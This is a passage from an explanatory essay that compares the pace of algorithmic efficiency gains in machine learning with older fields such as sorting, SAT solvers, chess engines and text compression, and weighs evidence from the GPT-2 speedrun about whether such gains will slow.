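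Hardware and data change along with the algorithms. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists compute, algorithms and data as joint drivers of progress, and says that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithms save more compute at larger scale, so progress in machine learning could slow if training compute stopped growing. A field such as sorting has no close equivalent to this cause of slowdown.

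Improvements in data may reach their own limits or extend the gains in efficiency. Apart from savings from cheaper hardware, the cost of GPT-2 fell roughly 100-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides this into rough guesses of 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from code and 8-fold from data. Gundlach thinks much of the apparent data gain came from using data better. GPT-2's developers trained on the same text many times, whereas later replications mostly used a larger collection once. Developers can eliminate that repetition only once, but they can keep making or selecting better text.

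The older records also come from fields with far less money than machine learning. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data alone. Growing effort makes a slowdown less likely in the near term, but it can also hide falling returns, as it did for computer chips. If AI companies' research budgets stopped growing, efficiency gains could slow even if there were still plenty of room for improvement.

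Supporters of further rapid progress can point to matrix multiplication and 3SUM, where apparent limits were only limits of the known methods. Those cases show that a long plateau is weak evidence of a limit, but they are a poor guide to useful speedups. The new 3SUM algorithm is slower than the old one at any practical size, while an AI company needs savings on the models it trains. Solvers and chess engines are better comparisons because their users also measured real running time or playing strength.

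Another weakness is how researchers chose the older fields. If people report mainly on problems with unusually fast progress, as Grace suspected, the sample makes rapid progress look more common than it is. Machine learning gets even more attention, so the same bias could affect its benchmarks. Developers can also tune models to popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is in ordinary use.

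The shrinking accuracy gains in Grace's machine learning data were a misleading sign of saturation, because percentage accuracy did not show how much efficiency could still improve. The compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, partly because researchers replaced its design with better ones.

### The closest match for each measure

No single older field is a good model for all of machine learning. The best comparison depends on what is being measured.

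| Measure in machine learning | Closest older record | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a fixed loss in the speedrun | Linear programming solvers | Small gains gave way to a jump when an old method met underused or new hardware. |
| Loss with a fixed amount of compute | Text compression | The floor is unknown, and gains look smaller near it. |
| Score on a fixed set of questions | SAT solvers on the 2004 instances | Few questions remain unsolved, while newer sets leave more room. |
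| Efficiency as training budgets grow | Chess engines | Newer designs gain more when they have more compute. |
| Running time of one fixed recipe | Comparison sorting | There is a calculable minimum, which a different method can avoid. |

The speedrun is the most relevant of these measures for AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips, because it also holds hardware fixed. Its main weakness is that its model has only 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Jordan accepts that some of the speedrun's techniques are unlikely to work on larger models.

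One early test of this was encouraging. The October 2024 recipe, which was three to four times as fast as the baseline at the original model size, also worked on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The larger model reached GPT-2's level on a standard test for $233 instead of $576, so most of the gain survived a 12-fold increase in size. METR notes that developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2, have since adopted Muon. Nobody has yet shown whether the n-gram hints behind the latest record would help as much at that scale.
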